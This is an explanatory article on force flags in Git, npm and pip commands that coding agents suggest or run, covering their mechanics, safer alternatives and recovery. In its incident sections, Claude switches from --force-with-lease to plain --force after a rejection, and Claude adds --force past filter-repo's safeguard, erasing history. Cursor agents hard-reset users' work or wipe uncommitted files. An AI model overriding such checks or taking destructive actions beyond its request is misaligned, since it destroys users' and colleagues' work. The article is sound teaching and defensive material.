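# Force flags in AI-generated Git, npm and pip commands

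## What force flags do and why the tools stop first

A force flag is an option that makes a command continue past a check that would normally stop it, or discard data that the tool would normally keep. Git, which most software teams use to record the history of their code, has several. So do npm and pip, which install other people's code for JavaScript and Python projects. Developers have long used these flags, sometimes with good reason. Language models now also recommend them, write them into files and run commands that include them.

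Suppose a coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and acts on their output) is working on a JavaScript project that uses version 18.2.0 of React, a library for building web interfaces. The agent tries to install another library that declares support only for React 17, and npm stops with an `ERESOLVE` error. The full message, reproduced on FixDevs, a solo developer's troubleshooting blog, lists the React version found and the range the library requires. It ends by offering two flags that install the library anyway, `--force` and `--legacy-peer-deps`, and warns that the result may be "incorrect (and potentially broken)". The agent repeats the command with `--force`. The error disappears, and the library now runs with a version of React outside its declared range.

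An anonymous, undated trial record on Relay lists an agent's attempts to fix the same kind of error. It lists both `npm install --force` and `--legacy-peer-deps` as failures. The first command "works", but the mismatch was still there when the program ran. According to the record, the agent finally succeeded by adding an override to the project's settings, which makes npm accept the project's own React for that one library. Nobody can check the record, so it is only an illustration. The override also may not have fixed the problem, since it changes nothing in the library's code.

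### What Git keeps, and where

A commit is a stored state of the project's files, linked to the commit or commits that came before it. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states and computes the differences between versions from them. A branch is a line of commits. Its most recent commit is called the tip, according to the glossary definitions reprinted in Zulip's *Important Git terms*. A marker called HEAD points to the branch in use.

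The working tree is the set of project files on disk, including edits not yet committed to Git. A developer adds edits to the staging area, which Git's documentation calls the index, and the next commit stores its contents. An edit that has been saved but neither staged nor committed exists only in the file, so Git has no copy of it.

A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a server, through which a team shares its work. Pushing sends local commits there and moves the remote branch to a new tip. By default, Git allows a push to an existing branch only when the old tip is an ancestor of the new one, so that the new history contains everything the old one did. Git rejects a non-fast-forward push because it would drop commits from the remote branch that the local branch does not contain.

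In the standard example, from Git's manual, two people start from the same commit. One adds a commit and pushes it. The other, who has not downloaded that commit, adds a different one and tries to push too. If Git accepted the second push, the branch would lose the first person's work and everyone would start building on a history without it, so Git rejects the push. adamj.eu's *Git* (2023), a post on forced pushes, shows the rejection message, which includes a hint to integrate the remote changes, for example with `git pull`, before pushing again. Unlike npm's ERESOLVE message, the hint doesn't mention a force flag.

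### What npm and pip check

A dependency is a package that a project or another package needs to work. Projects usually specify a range of versions rather than one exact version. In npm, for example, `^17.0.0` accepts later releases of version 17 but not version 18. The resolver is the part of a package manager that has to find a combination of versions that fits every range.

npm then writes the result to a lockfile, a file recording the exact package versions chosen, so that later installs repeat them. The ranges themselves stay in another file, `package.json`. According to npm, a plain `npm install` uses the locked versions as long as they satisfy those ranges, and otherwise resolves again and updates the lockfile. Build servers often run `npm ci`, a stricter command that requires the two files to agree.

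React in the opening case was a peer dependency, a package that the project must supply for a library to use, within a version range the library states. For example, a library of React buttons and menus uses the project's copy of React instead of bringing its own. This avoids duplicates, but the project and all its React libraries must then use the same version. According to FixDevs, npm began refusing to install over version conflicts in npm 7. npm's documentation says that conflicts deep in the dependency graph produce only a warning by default, even if a package ends up with a peer dependency outside its stated range, so FixDevs is too broad in describing every conflict since npm 7 as blocking.

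pip's check concerns ownership. Many Linux distributions ship a copy of Python that their own programs rely on, and a separate package manager, such as `apt` on Debian, keeps track of what that copy contains. If pip changes the same packages, the distribution's records no longer match what is on disk. The result can be confusing or, at worst, can break the operating system, in the judgement of the Python Packaging User Guide's *Externally Managed Environments*, the specification that pip follows here.

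An externally managed environment is a Python installation marked by a file named `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED` as belonging to the operating system or another package manager. Pip stops before installing if it finds this file and is not running inside a virtual environment, which is a separate directory of Python packages for one project, isolated from the system's packages. The usual remedy is to create a virtual environment, which takes one command. The scheme is voluntary, so a copy of Python that a user compiles from source has no such file, and pip installs into it freely.

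### Three effects behind one word

An option's name is a poor guide to its effect. Neither `git reset --hard` nor `--legacy-peer-deps` contains the word "force", and `git push origin +main` has no flag at all, yet its plus sign does the same thing as `--force`. It is more useful to check whether a command replaces shared history, discards local work, or skips a compatibility or ownership check.

`git push --force` switches off the ancestor check and replaces the remote branch's history with the local branch's. Commits that existed only in the old history may no longer belong to any branch, and Git's clean-up on the server may later delete them. The manual reserves the option for "a case where you do mean to lose history". For example, a developer who has pushed a commit and then corrected it can reasonably overwrite the earlier version if they are certain that nobody has fetched it, but an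 agent that has looked only at the local files cannot be certain of that.

`git reset --hard` discards local work without first refusing or showing an error. It moves the current branch to a chosen commit and overwrites the files on disk to match. Git's default mode, `--mixed`, leaves those files alone, and `--keep` aborts if a file it would have to change has local edits. `--hard` still counts as a force flag because it destroys work the default would have kept. Git saves the old tip of the branch as ORIG_HEAD before it starts, which helps recover commits but not uncommitted edits.

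With npm and pip, the flag skips a check and the installation goes ahead. `--legacy-peer-deps` makes npm ignore peer dependencies. `--force` is broader, and npm's *Config* lists eleven protections and prompts that it affects across npm's commands. For example, it allows conflicting peer dependencies in the project, packages that require a different version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), and the removal of an entire published package from the public registry. pip's `--break-system-packages` skips the ownership check, and its name sounds risky on purpose, as the specification calls for.

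An install that succeeds with `--legacy-peer-deps` may do no immediate damage. It may cause a crash weeks later, or never. FixDevs considers the option safe in most cases because many libraries work with a wider range of versions than they declare. This is plausible, but the blog offers no figures for it. npm's maintainers advise against the option because other packages may rely on the requirements it stops enforcing.

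### Who can still stop the command

A generated command is one that a model suggests in chat, writes into a script or configuration file, or runs itself. The same command carries different risks in each case, mainly because different people can intervene.

In chat, the user decides whether to paste the command into a terminal. This is a safeguard, but a weak one when the user asked for help because they didn't understand the error. Both `git push` and `npm install` accept `--dry-run`, which reports what the command would do without doing it.

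A force flag saved in a file lasts longer than one typed in a terminal. A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building a container image, which is a packaged environment in which software runs. A CI (continuous integration) script contains the commands that a server runs whenever the code changes. A force flag in either file applies to every build, including builds with conflicts that didn't exist when the model wrote the line. An npm setting in a project's `.npmrc` file or in an environment variable has the same lasting effect, but the flag doesn't appear in the install command. The person who reviews the change can reject the flag or setting, but after that it stays until someone has a reason to read the file again.

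People put these flags in build scripts without help from a model. In *Not able to run npm ci*, a thread on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, the user fcomir-io asked how to make the service use `--legacy-peer-deps` in its builds. In another thread there, *failed deployment*, jorgeferrarice answered an ERESOLVE error by suggesting either installing an older version of one library or keeping the conflicting versions and adding the legacy peer setting to the build's install command.

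Whether pip blocks an install often depends on the base image. PythonSpeed's *Externally managed environments* found that a plain `pip install` fails in the `ubuntu:24.04` and `debian:12` images but works in Docker's official `python:3.13-slim-bookworm`. In the forum thread *PEP 668*, named after the proposal that introduced the check, one developer planned to use `--break-system-packages` in Dockerfiles instead of deleting the marker file that triggers it, because the flag would be more informative to anyone reading them.

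When an agent runs the command itself, a person can intervene only just before it executes, and with some settings no person is involved at that point. The only safeguards left are the limits someone set up beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes these limits for one family of coding agents: a sandbox that by default blocks network access and confines file edits to the current workspace, user approval for commands that need to run outside it, and rules that users and administrators can configure. Blocking network access stops a forced push to a server, but confining edits to the workspace does not by itself protect the user's uncommitted work, which is in the workspace.

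OpenAI warns in its system card that even a mild instruction such as "reset the branch" can involve destructive operations, including `git reset --hard` and `push --force`. It also reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made.

The owner of a remote repository can also configure it to refuse non-fast-forward pushes. Neither a person nor an AI tool can override that refusal by pushing with `--force`.

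### Four questions, and what counts as habitual

The same questions apply to every force flag, whoever proposes it: which check it skips, what someone could lose, who that belongs to, and whether they can get it back. The table gives initial answers for the main cases. In the table, "reflog" means Git's local, time-limited record of where branches and HEAD pointed.

| Command | Check waived | Possible loss | Whose | Recovery |
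|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git push --force` | The new history must contain the old | Commits on the remote branch | Everyone who uses the branch | Possible while some copy still holds the commits |
| `git reset --hard` | None; the command does not stop first | Uncommitted edits; commits no longer on the branch | Whoever made them, often the user | Commits, usually, through the reflog; unstaged edits, not from Git |
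| `npm install` with `--force` or `--legacy-peer-deps` | Agreement on peer dependency versions | Assurance that the packages work together | The project and its users | Usually, from an earlier `package.json` and lockfile |
| `pip install --break-system-packages` | The operating system's claim to its Python | Working system programs | Everyone who uses the machine | Depends on which packages changed |

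People usually pay too little attention to whose work a command destroys. A developer who runs `git reset --hard` after a failed experiment discards their own work, but an agent that runs it in a directory where the user has been editing destroys someone else's. Coddy's tutorial *git reset hard* distinguishes, as the table does, between committed work, which is usually recoverable afterwards, and uncommitted changes, which the command discards.

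A person or model uses a force flag habitually when they choose it before examining the cause of the conflict. This definition doesn't depend on whether the flag does damage. A developer who makes sure nobody else has fetched a commit before overwriting it is not acting out of habit. The Railway user fcomir-io used the flag habitually, because they asked for it first. They posted details of the packages involved only after someone asked whether they had any interest in fixing the conflict, and they replied that they did but had no idea where to start.

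A command on its own is poor evidence that someone used a force flag out of habit. Whoever added `--legacy-peer-deps` to a Dockerfile may have investigated the conflict for an hour or not at all. An agent's log is more useful because it shows whether the agent looked into the conflict before retrying.

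## When Git rejects a push: git push --force

A coding agent that finishes a task usually has to push its commits, and by then someone else may have pushed to the same branch. If so, Git rejects the agent's push. The agent can download the other person's work and combine it with its own, or it can repeat the command with `--force`.

### The fast-forward check

By default, Git accepts a push to an existing branch only if the new tip is a descendant of the old one. Git's manual calls this kind of update a fast-forward. The check doesn't cover the files themselves, so a commit that deletes the whole project passes if it descends from the old tip.

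Suppose a team shares a branch, `main`, whose latest commit is B. An agent clones the repository, and while it works, a colleague pushes commits C and D. The agent then commits E on top of B.

```
          C---D     main on the server
         /
 ---A---B
         \
          E         main in the agent's clone
```

The agent runs `git push`. D is not an ancestor of E, so Git rejects it:

```
 ! [rejected]        main -> main (fetch first)
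```

The words in brackets mean the clone doesn't have the colleague's commits yet. If the agent downloads them but doesn't combine them with E, the next push fails with `(non-fast-forward)`, which is the message adamj.eu shows. In both cases the server's branch doesn't change and E stays in the clone.

Git rejects a push that changes an existing tag, a fixed name for one commit, often a release. But it allows a push that creates or deletes a branch unless the server's settings forbid it. Servers normally refuse to delete their default branch, usually `main`, but other branches often have no such protection. An agent could therefore delete a shared remote branch called `feature` with `git push origin :feature`, then push its own version as if the branch were new. This has the same effect as a forced push, but anyone searching the agent's log for `--force` would miss it.

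### What --force does to the branch

With `git push --force`, the example ends like this:

```
          C---D     on no branch
         /
 ---A---B---E       main on the server
```

C and D remain on the server for a while, but no branch contains them. The colleague's changes are also gone from the files on `main`, and no commit records their removal. The log shows only A, B and E. The colleague may not notice until a bug they fixed comes back.

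Git reports the forced push in one line, with made-up commit identifiers here:

```
 + d41f0c2...e7a93b5 main -> main (forced update)
```

The plus sign and the three dots mark a forced update. The first identifier is D and the second is E. Git doesn't list or count the commits the branch lost, but the line is worth keeping because it contains the identifier of the old tip.

`--force` also switches off the rule about tags and any `--force-with-lease` check in the same command, so adding the safer flag without deleting `--force` gives no protection. `--force` applies to every branch that the command pushes. By default Git pushes only the current branch, but developers can set it to push every branch whose name exists both locally and on the server. A forced push would then also reset the server's copies of the other branches to the developer's versions, which may be out of date. Putting a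 plus sign before a branch name, as in `git push origin +main`, limits the force to that branch. `--mirror` overwrites every branch and tag on the server and deletes those that don't exist locally.

### --force-with-lease, and how a fetch defeats it

Each clone records where the server's branches were when it last checked. The record for `main` is called a remote-tracking branch and is usually named `origin/main`. `git fetch` downloads new commits and updates this record without changing the local branch or the files.

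`--force-with-lease` allows a forced push only if the server's branch still matches the clone's record of it. In the example, the agent's clone has `main` recorded at B, but the server's `main` is now at D, so Git rejects the push and C and D remain on the server. *Force push with care* (Costa, 2016) gives the message in this case as "stale info".

Suppose the agent now runs only `git fetch`. Its record of the server moves from B to D, but its own branch still ends at E, which is built on B and doesn't include C or D. If the agent repeats the push, its record matches the server, so Git accepts it and drops C and D, even if the agent never looked at either commit.

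Git's manual warns that programs that fetch in the background remove the protection of `--force-with-lease` without the user noticing. A developer writing about coding agents on Karakun's developer site says that an editor, a script or the agent itself might fetch. The developer had assumed that `--force-with-lease` was the safe way to force a push, but when they tested it after a fetch, the push went through and discarded two commits.

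Fetching is the right first step after a rejected push, but an agent that fetches and then retries with `--force-with-lease` has removed the one check protecting the colleague's work. Someone reading its log might even think the agent had been careful.

One remedy is to name the expected commit in the command, as in `--force-with-lease=main:B`, where B stands for the commit's identifier. A fetch then doesn't change which commit Git expects. Git's manual suggests tagging the starting point before rewriting anything and naming that tag in the push. It also describes every form of the option without an explicit commit as experimental.

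The other remedy is to add `--force-if-includes`. Git then checks the local branch's reflog, which records the commits the branch has pointed to. The push goes ahead only if the server's last known tip is reachable from one of those commits. In the example, the agent's branch has pointed to B and then E. Neither has D in its history, so Git rejects the push even after a fetch. If the agent merges D into its branch, the reflog gains a commit with D in its history, and the check passes.

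`--force-if-includes` checks what the local branch once contained, which may differ from what the agent is about to push. An agent that merged D, undid the merge and then pushed E would pass the check and still drop C and D. It also has no effect without `--force-with-lease`, or when the lease names an expected commit.

The table shows what happens to the example under each command while E is still built directly on B.

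| Command | Before a fetch | After a bare `git fetch` |
|---|---|---|
| `git push` | Rejected | Rejected |
| `git push --force` | Drops C and D | Drops C and D |
| `git push --force-with-lease` | Rejected | Drops C and D |
| `git push --force-with-lease=main:B` | Rejected | Rejected |
| `git push --force-with-lease --force-if-includes` | Rejected | Rejected |

### The ordinary repair, and when to force

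In most cases no force flag is necessary. The repair is to fetch, look at what arrived, combine it with the local work and push again:

```
git fetch
git log main..origin/main
git merge origin/main
git push
```

The second command lists the commits that are on the server but not in the local branch, here C and D, with their authors and messages. The merge creates a new commit with both E and D as parents. D is now an ancestor of the new tip, so the last command does an ordinary fast-forward push.

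Running `git rebase origin/main` instead of the merge puts a new copy of E on top of D, so the history stays linear. This rewrites E, but E has never left the agent's clone, so nobody else can have built on it. If another colleague pushes in the meantime, Git rejects the agent's push again and the agent repeats the steps.

`git pull` fetches and then merges or rebases in one command, so the agent can't review the incoming commits before combining them with its own. That review matters even when Git finds no conflict, because changes to different lines can still break each other. The agent should run the tests again before it pushes.

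The same rejection can also appear when no colleague is involved. Suppose the agent pushes a commit, notices a typo and runs `git commit --amend`, which replaces the last commit with a corrected one. The version on the server isn't an ancestor of the correction, so Git rejects the next push. Git's usual advice to pull is unhelpful here because pulling would combine the old version with its replacement. `git log main..origin/main` would show only the agent's original commit.

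Forcing is reasonable there as long as nobody has fetched the old commit. The same is true of a private branch that a developer tidies before asking for a review, for instance by combining six small commits into one. Using `--force-with-lease --force-if-includes` on that branch usually prevents a loss if someone else turns out to be working on it, and does no harm otherwise.

People do rewrite published history, though the best available figures don't show how often they do it by reflex. In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) used Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly visits public repositories and keeps what it finds. They compared successive visits to 111 million Git repositories and found that previously archived commits had disappeared from 1.22 million of them, or 1.10%.

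Pull request branches, which hold proposed changes the project hasn't yet accepted, accounted for 37.57% of the observed alterations. Developers often rewrite these branches on purpose. Another 11.39% of the alterations were on `main` or its older equivalent, `master`, where other people are far more likely to depend on the history. Altered histories were more common in popular projects, appearing in about 3.4% of GitHub repositories with 100 to 999 stars (a rough measure of popularity), compared with 0.3% of those with one star or none. In repositories with at least 100 stars, though, only 1.8% of the alterations were on main branches.

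These numbers are a poor baseline for judging agents. The archive doesn't record a rewrite that someone reverses between two visits, and it counts several rewrites between visits as one. The paper also uses "alterations" for two very different totals, 12.5 billion and 8.7 million, so the share of repositories is safer to quote than either. The baseline isn't purely human either, because 9.56% of the alterations were on branches belonging to Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies and rewrites its own proposals. Most importantly, the study doesn't count pushes, and to compare people with agents, researchers would need to know how often each forces a push after Git has rejected it.

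### An agent that overrode the lease

The developer who tested the lease for Karakun did so after a close call. By the developer's account, Claude amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`, but Git rejected the push because the clone's information about the remote branch was stale. Claude immediately pushed again with plain `--force`, without fetching or looking at the remote branch, and the push succeeded.

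Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit. Claude might have run the same command after investigating the rejection, but it hadn't investigated. The rejection meant that the server's branch didn't match the clone's record of it, and the account doesn't give the reason. If a colleague's commit had caused the mismatch, the second push would have removed it.

One case like this shows that an agent can start with the safer flag and drop it when it blocks the push, but not how often that happens. People are more likely to write up a session that alarmed them than one in which the agent stopped at a rejection and asked for help. Only repeated tests, such as laboratory evaluations of destructive actions, can give a rate.

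The same developer had a worse incident two weeks earlier that involved no force flag. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model, wrote a test that accidentally ran a real script, and the script pushed a broken configuration file to the `main` branches of two repositories. Claude tried to undo this from clones that contained only the latest commit. With no earlier commit to compare against, Git treated the latest one as having created every file, so undoing it meant deleting everything. Claude committed the result without reading it and pushed, deleting 151 files in one repository and 723 in the other.

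Git accepted those pushes because the new commits came after the old ones, as the fast-forward check requires. This order also kept the earlier commits in the branches' histories, so Claude was able to reverse the damage by restoring the files from full clones. A ban on force flags would have blocked the harmless push but not the two destructive ones.

### Getting overwritten commits back

In the example with C and D, the best place to look for D is the colleague's computer. A forced push changes the server but not other clones, so the colleague's own `main` still ends at D. They can push it under a new name with `git push origin main:recovered`, and someone can then merge that branch into `main`. Forcing D back over E would be a mistake because it would drop E and anything people have built on it since. The colleague should save D somewhere before resetting their branch to match the server.

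The agent's clone contains C and D only if the agent fetched them before it forced the push. In that case, the reflog of `origin/main` shows where `origin/main` pointed before the push. Otherwise, the agent's terminal output should still contain D's identifier, which is useful if the server hasn't yet deleted the commit.

To recover the lost work, a developer runs `git reflog`, finds the line from before the accident and gives that commit a branch name, for example `git branch recovered d41f0c2`. The practitioner's guide *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* recommends this as the cautious option because the developer can inspect the commit before changing anything else. It also notes that a fresh clone starts with an empty reflog, so downloading the repository again won't bring the record back.

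Lost commits can be recovered only for a limited time. By default, Git removes reflog entries after 90 days, with a separate limit for entries that the current branch no longer leads to. According to the guide, the practical limit is roughly 30 days. On a server, commits outside any branch last until Git's clean-up command, `git gc`, removes them. Older documentation for the command lists two weeks as the default minimum age for deleting stray objects. Administrators can change all of these settings, so it is better to recover commits the same day.

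Recovery is much harder when no second copy exists. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes what happened when its author asked Claude to remove a file from the entire history of a project that nobody had pushed. Claude made a backup branch and ran `git filter-repo`, a tool for rewriting history. When the tool's safeguard stopped it, Claude added `--force`. The tool then rewrote every branch, including the backup, and ran Git's clean-up, which deleted the old commits. This reduced the history from about 32 commits to 7.

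The author eventually rebuilt the project from Claude Code's logs, which record the edits and commands of each session. That worked because Claude had written nearly all of the project. Restoring from a copy outside the repository, such as one made with `git bundle`, would have been simpler. A backup branch protects against an ordinary reset or rebase, but does little against a tool that rewrites all branches at once.

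### When the push was meant to remove a secret

Developers and agents sometimes force a push to remove a password or an access key they have committed. They rewrite the history without it and force the result onto the server. But the server is slow to delete the old commits, so the secret can still be recovered, just as lost work can.

On GitHub, the old commit may remain available to anyone who has its identifier. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, it can survive in other people's clones, forks (separate copies of the project under other accounts), pull requests that refer to it and cached pages on GitHub itself. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains that this is partly because GitHub stores the commits of a repository and all its forks together, so a commit dropped from one of them stays visible through the shared store. After a forced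 push, the pull request still mentions the dropped commits, so a stranger can find their identifiers there.

GitHub advises revoking or replacing the secret first. Once a key no longer works, it hardly matters who can read it, and rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble. GitHub's support staff can delete cached pages and references in pull requests, but they do so only when the data is sensitive and replacing the credentials wouldn't remove the risk. They can't remove data from other people's clones.

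The secret can also come back if a colleague with an old clone runs `git pull` and then `git push`, because Git merges the old history into the new one and uploads the secret again. In the earlier example, the colleague could have restored C and D with the same two commands.

Rapaport and colleagues found traces of these attempts in 75,000 repositories, where people had rewritten history and removed files whose names suggest keys or passwords. Such files don't always contain secrets, but the researchers checked a random sample by hand and found real credentials, including some for production systems. The archive still had the files. If an agent deletes a key from the history, forces the push and reports the leak as fixed, anyone who copied the key can still use it.

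## When local files and the remote differ: git reset --hard

A forced push makes the server match a local branch, while `git reset --hard origin/main` makes the local branch and the files on disk match the clone's record of the server. The reset doesn't change the server, so other people's commits are safe. But it can discard work that exists only on this computer, some of which Git may never have stored.

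### When the command comes up

A blocked pull is a common trigger for a hard reset. Suppose a developer has an uncommitted edit to `ui.py`, and a colleague has pushed a change to the same file. `git pull` stops with an error that lists the file and includes an instruction to commit or stash the edit first. A hard reset removes the error by deleting the edit.

The command also comes up when two branches have diverged, meaning each has commits the other lacks. Recent versions of `git pull` stop until the user chooses between merging and rebasing. A hard reset to `origin/main` avoids the choice by dropping the local commits from the branch.

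A merge can also fail halfway and leave conflict markers in the files. Git's manual uses `git reset --hard` to clean up after a pull that ended in conflicts, which suits a directory with no other uncommitted edits. In another example, where the directory does have uncommitted edits, the manual warns against the hard reset and uses `git reset --merge`.

Sometimes a user types "undo that" when there is no error. They may mean the last commit, the last edit or the last few hours of work. A hard reset to an earlier commit undoes all three, which is usually more than the user wanted.

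### What the three modes change

All three main modes of `git reset` move the current branch to a chosen commit. They differ in what else they change.

| Mode | Branch | Staging area | Working tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--soft` | Moves to the commit | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `--mixed` (default) | Moves to the commit | Matches the commit | Unchanged |
| `--hard` | Moves to the commit | Matches the commit | Tracked files match the commit |

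Tracked files are those that someone has committed or staged. `git reset --hard` moves the branch that is currently checked out. If an agent working on `feature` runs `git reset --hard origin/main` to update `main`, the command moves `feature` and leaves `main` where it was.

According to *Doing a hard reset* in Git from the Bottom Up, a hard reset to an earlier commit is equivalent to a soft reset to that commit followed by a plain `git reset --hard`. The first step is easy to reverse, and only the second can destroy uncommitted edits.

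The other two modes, `--soft` and `--mixed`, don't change local files, but using them instead of a merge can undo a colleague's work. In the earlier example, the server has commits C and D, and the local branch has E, built on B. After `git reset --soft origin/main`, the branch ends at D, but the staging area still holds the files as they were in E, without the colleague's changes. The next commit therefore reverses C and D, and because it comes after D, Git accepts the push without a force flag. The same happens after `--mixed` if the agent then stages everything.

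`--keep` is the better choice for dropping commits while keeping uncommitted edits, since it aborts if both touch the same file. `--merge` keeps unstaged edits but can discard staged ones, as the tables in Git's manual show.

### One reset, four pieces of work

Suppose a developer and an agent share a directory, with `main` checked out. The developer has made commit E and hasn't pushed it. They have also edited `api.py` and staged the edit, edited `ui.py` without staging it, and started a new file, `notes.md`, which they have never added to Git. A colleague has meanwhile pushed C and D. The developer asks for the latest version, and the agent runs:

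```
git fetch
git reset --hard origin/main
```

Git prints one line, with a made-up identifier and message here:

```
HEAD is now at d41f0c2 Fix date parsing
```

That is commit D. The line gives no hint that anything has disappeared.

**The unpushed commit**, E, is still in Git's store, although no branch contains it. `ORIG_HEAD` points to it, and the reflog lists it as `HEAD@{1}`. Running `git branch rescued ORIG_HEAD` puts it on a new branch called `rescued`. Another reset or a merge would change `ORIG_HEAD`, and the developer should then look for E in the reflog. The time limits for recovering E are the same as for commits that a forced push has overwritten.

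**The staged edit** may also survive. When the developer ran `git add`, Git copied the contents of `api.py` into its store as an object called a blob. The reset removed the staging area's reference to the blob but not the blob itself. `git fsck --lost-found` searches for objects that nothing refers to any more, and Git's manual for that command says it writes the contents of such blobs into files under `.git/lost-found/other/`. These files don't have their original names, so the quickest way to find the right one is to search for a phrase from the lost edit:

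```
git fsck --lost-found
grep -rl "parse_token" .git/lost-found/other
```

This recovers the file as it was when the developer staged it, but any later edits are lost. The reflog doesn't protect a blob that was never part of a commit, so Git's clean-up can delete the blob sooner than it would delete E.

Git can't restore the unstaged edit to `ui.py` because it never had a copy. If the file is still open in an editor, the undo history may contain the lost text. Some editors also keep snapshots, and the computer may have a backup.

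**The untracked file** stays where it is unless commit D contains a file with the same name. An older edition of Git's manual says that untracked files in the way of tracked ones "are simply deleted", and the current edition says that a hard reset may overwrite them. `git pull` would have stopped at that point. `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files whether or not they are in the way.

If the developer had staged the new file with `git add notes.md`, Git would have treated it as tracked, and the reset would have removed it from disk because D doesn't contain it. `git fsck` could then find the blob that holds its contents.

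### Getting past the error without losing work

When local edits block a pull, the developer can put them aside and bring them back afterwards:

```
git stash push -u
git pull
git stash pop
```

The `-u` option includes untracked files. If the last command runs into a conflict, Git keeps the stash, so the original edits still exist. Stashes are easy to forget, though, and a temporary branch is better for work that has to last longer than a few minutes:

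```
git switch -c wip
git add -A
git commit -m "WIP"
git switch main
```

In the example, `wip` would contain commit E and all three uncommitted pieces of work, so a hard reset of `main` would lose none of them. Git's manual has a similar example, which creates a branch called `topic/wip` before resetting `master`. The manual's snapshot for interrupted work uses `git commit -a`, which leaves out untracked files. `git add -A` includes them, except ignored files, so someone should check the commit for passwords before pushing the branch.

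Diverged branches can be reconciled with a merge or rebase, which also resolves a rejected push. If a merge goes wrong, `git merge --abort` returns to the state before it began, and `git rebase --abort` does the same for a rebase. Both discard any conflict resolutions the developer has already made. Committing before a merge is wise because Git can't always reconstruct edits that were uncommitted when the merge started. A plain `git reset --hard` also ends a merge, but it discards unrelated uncommitted edits too. During a rebase, it discards uncommitted changes but leaves the rebase unfinished, which can confuse whoever runs the next command.

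Often only one file is the problem. `git restore ui.py` discards the unstaged edits in that file, and `git restore --source=origin/main ui.py` replaces it with the server's version. Both commands leave other files unchanged, but the discarded edits are no easier to recover than after a hard reset, so it is worth checking them with `git diff ui.py` first.

When a user says "undo that", the assistant should ask what they want to undo and whether it has been pushed before suggesting a command. If the user means the last commit and nobody else has it, `git reset --soft HEAD~1` removes the commit and leaves its changes staged. If the commit is already on the server, `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses it, and an ordinary push then works. A hard reset would remove the published commit only from the local branch, and the user would have to force the next push to remove it from the server.

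If the user means the agent's uncommitted edits, Git is little help because it doesn't record who made them. The agent has to reverse its edits one by one, using its record of the session.

### When a hard reset is the right command

A hard reset suits a directory whose contents all came from the server, such as a build machine's clone. It also suits a failed experiment that the user has looked at and asked to discard, a condition that Claude Code's auto mode now checks for. Two commands show what is at stake:

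```
git status
git log origin/main..main
```

The first command, `git status`, lists uncommitted edits and untracked files. The second lists local commits that aren't on the remote branch. `git status` doesn't show ignored files, such as private settings, and a reset can overwrite an ignored file if the target commit contains a file at the same path.

If both commands show nothing, an ordinary `git pull` will usually be enough. A hard reset is more useful after a colleague has deliberately rewritten the remote branch. The local branch still has the old versions of the colleague's commits, and merging would bring them back. Once the developer confirms that the second list contains only those old versions, resetting to `origin/main` is the simplest way to accept the new history.

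### Who or what ran the reset

Two reports from March 2026 show why files reverting during an agent's session isn't enough evidence to blame the agent. *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026), a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, links to a bug report about Anthropic's coding agent. According to the bug report, Claude Code was resetting a project every ten minutes.

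A commenter called Jarred investigated and said that Claude Code had no code that ran `git reset --hard`. The person who filed the report later updated it with the cause, a tool they had built and were testing on the same computer. The tool hard-reset the directory each time it checked the remote for changes.

The reporter had checked for running Git processes every tenth of a second and found none. Another commenter, kccqzy, pointed out that a Git command can finish in less time than that, and suggested replacing `git` with a small script that logs every call before passing it on. In *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, Zhang says the tool used GitPython, a Python library, and suggests that such libraries are hard to spot because they don't start the `git` program. But GitPython normally does start it, so kccqzy's explanation is more convincing.

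The other report concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Dmitry_Razumovskiy, 2026) describes a session of about two and a half hours in which uncommitted changes to 45 files vanished from the directory while the agent was only reading and searching files. Cursor's staff said the editor's checkpoints don't use Git and that an internal operation of the editor was the likely cause, but they hadn't identified the trigger when the discussion ended.

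Dmitry_Razumovskiy had asked Cursor's own agent to collect the evidence, so most of the case came from the product under suspicion. Git's records do support the timing, with a stash at 22:05:10 and a reset one second later. A single `git stash` leaves both traces, because it saves the edits and then resets the files, so there may have been no separate reset command. The stash also made the edits recoverable. They had never been staged, and someone had since dropped the stash, but `git fsck` still found the commit that held them.

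A reflog entry that reads `reset: moving to HEAD` is weak evidence that an agent ran `git reset --hard`, because the reflog doesn't record which program ran the command or whether the reset was soft or hard. The agent's command log is a better place to look.

### Resets that a model chose

The clearest example is an older one, *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, in which a Cursor user describes asking for the right Git syntax to help a colleague. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied a `git fetch` command and then ran the hard reset in the user's own project, destroying hours of work. The problem was in the colleague's repository, so nothing in the user's files called for a reset. Cursor's auto-run setting was on, so the agent didn't need the user's approval to run the command.

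In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter said that Claude had discarded their work a few times and described the typical sequence. Claude stashes the current changes, although its instructions forbid this. It then bulk-edits far too many files with `sed`, a text-replacement program. When it restores the stash, the old changes conflict with the new ones and nothing runs. Claude decides it can't fix the problem and does a hard reset.

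By that point Claude has caused most of the mess, but the reset also deletes any edits the user has made in the meantime. The stashed changes may have survived, since Git keeps a stash that it couldn't restore cleanly. Running `git stash list` before any further clean-up would show whether the stash was still there.

In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a report from the summer of 2026, James_Prejsnar (2026) describes asking Cursor's agent, running Cursor Grok 4.5, to restructure a Java program without stopping until it had finished. The agent divided the work among subagents that edited the same directory at the same time and overwrote each other's changes. Its attempts to recover then wiped uncommitted work, along with policy files for AI tools that nobody had ever committed.

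The report is vague about which commands ran, mentioning both `git reset --hard` and `git clean`-style clean-up. If the policy files were untracked, `git clean` is more likely to have deleted them, because a hard reset normally leaves untracked files in place. Cursor's staff accepted that the agent had run destructive commands unattended and blamed the combination of the auto-run setting and the shared directory.

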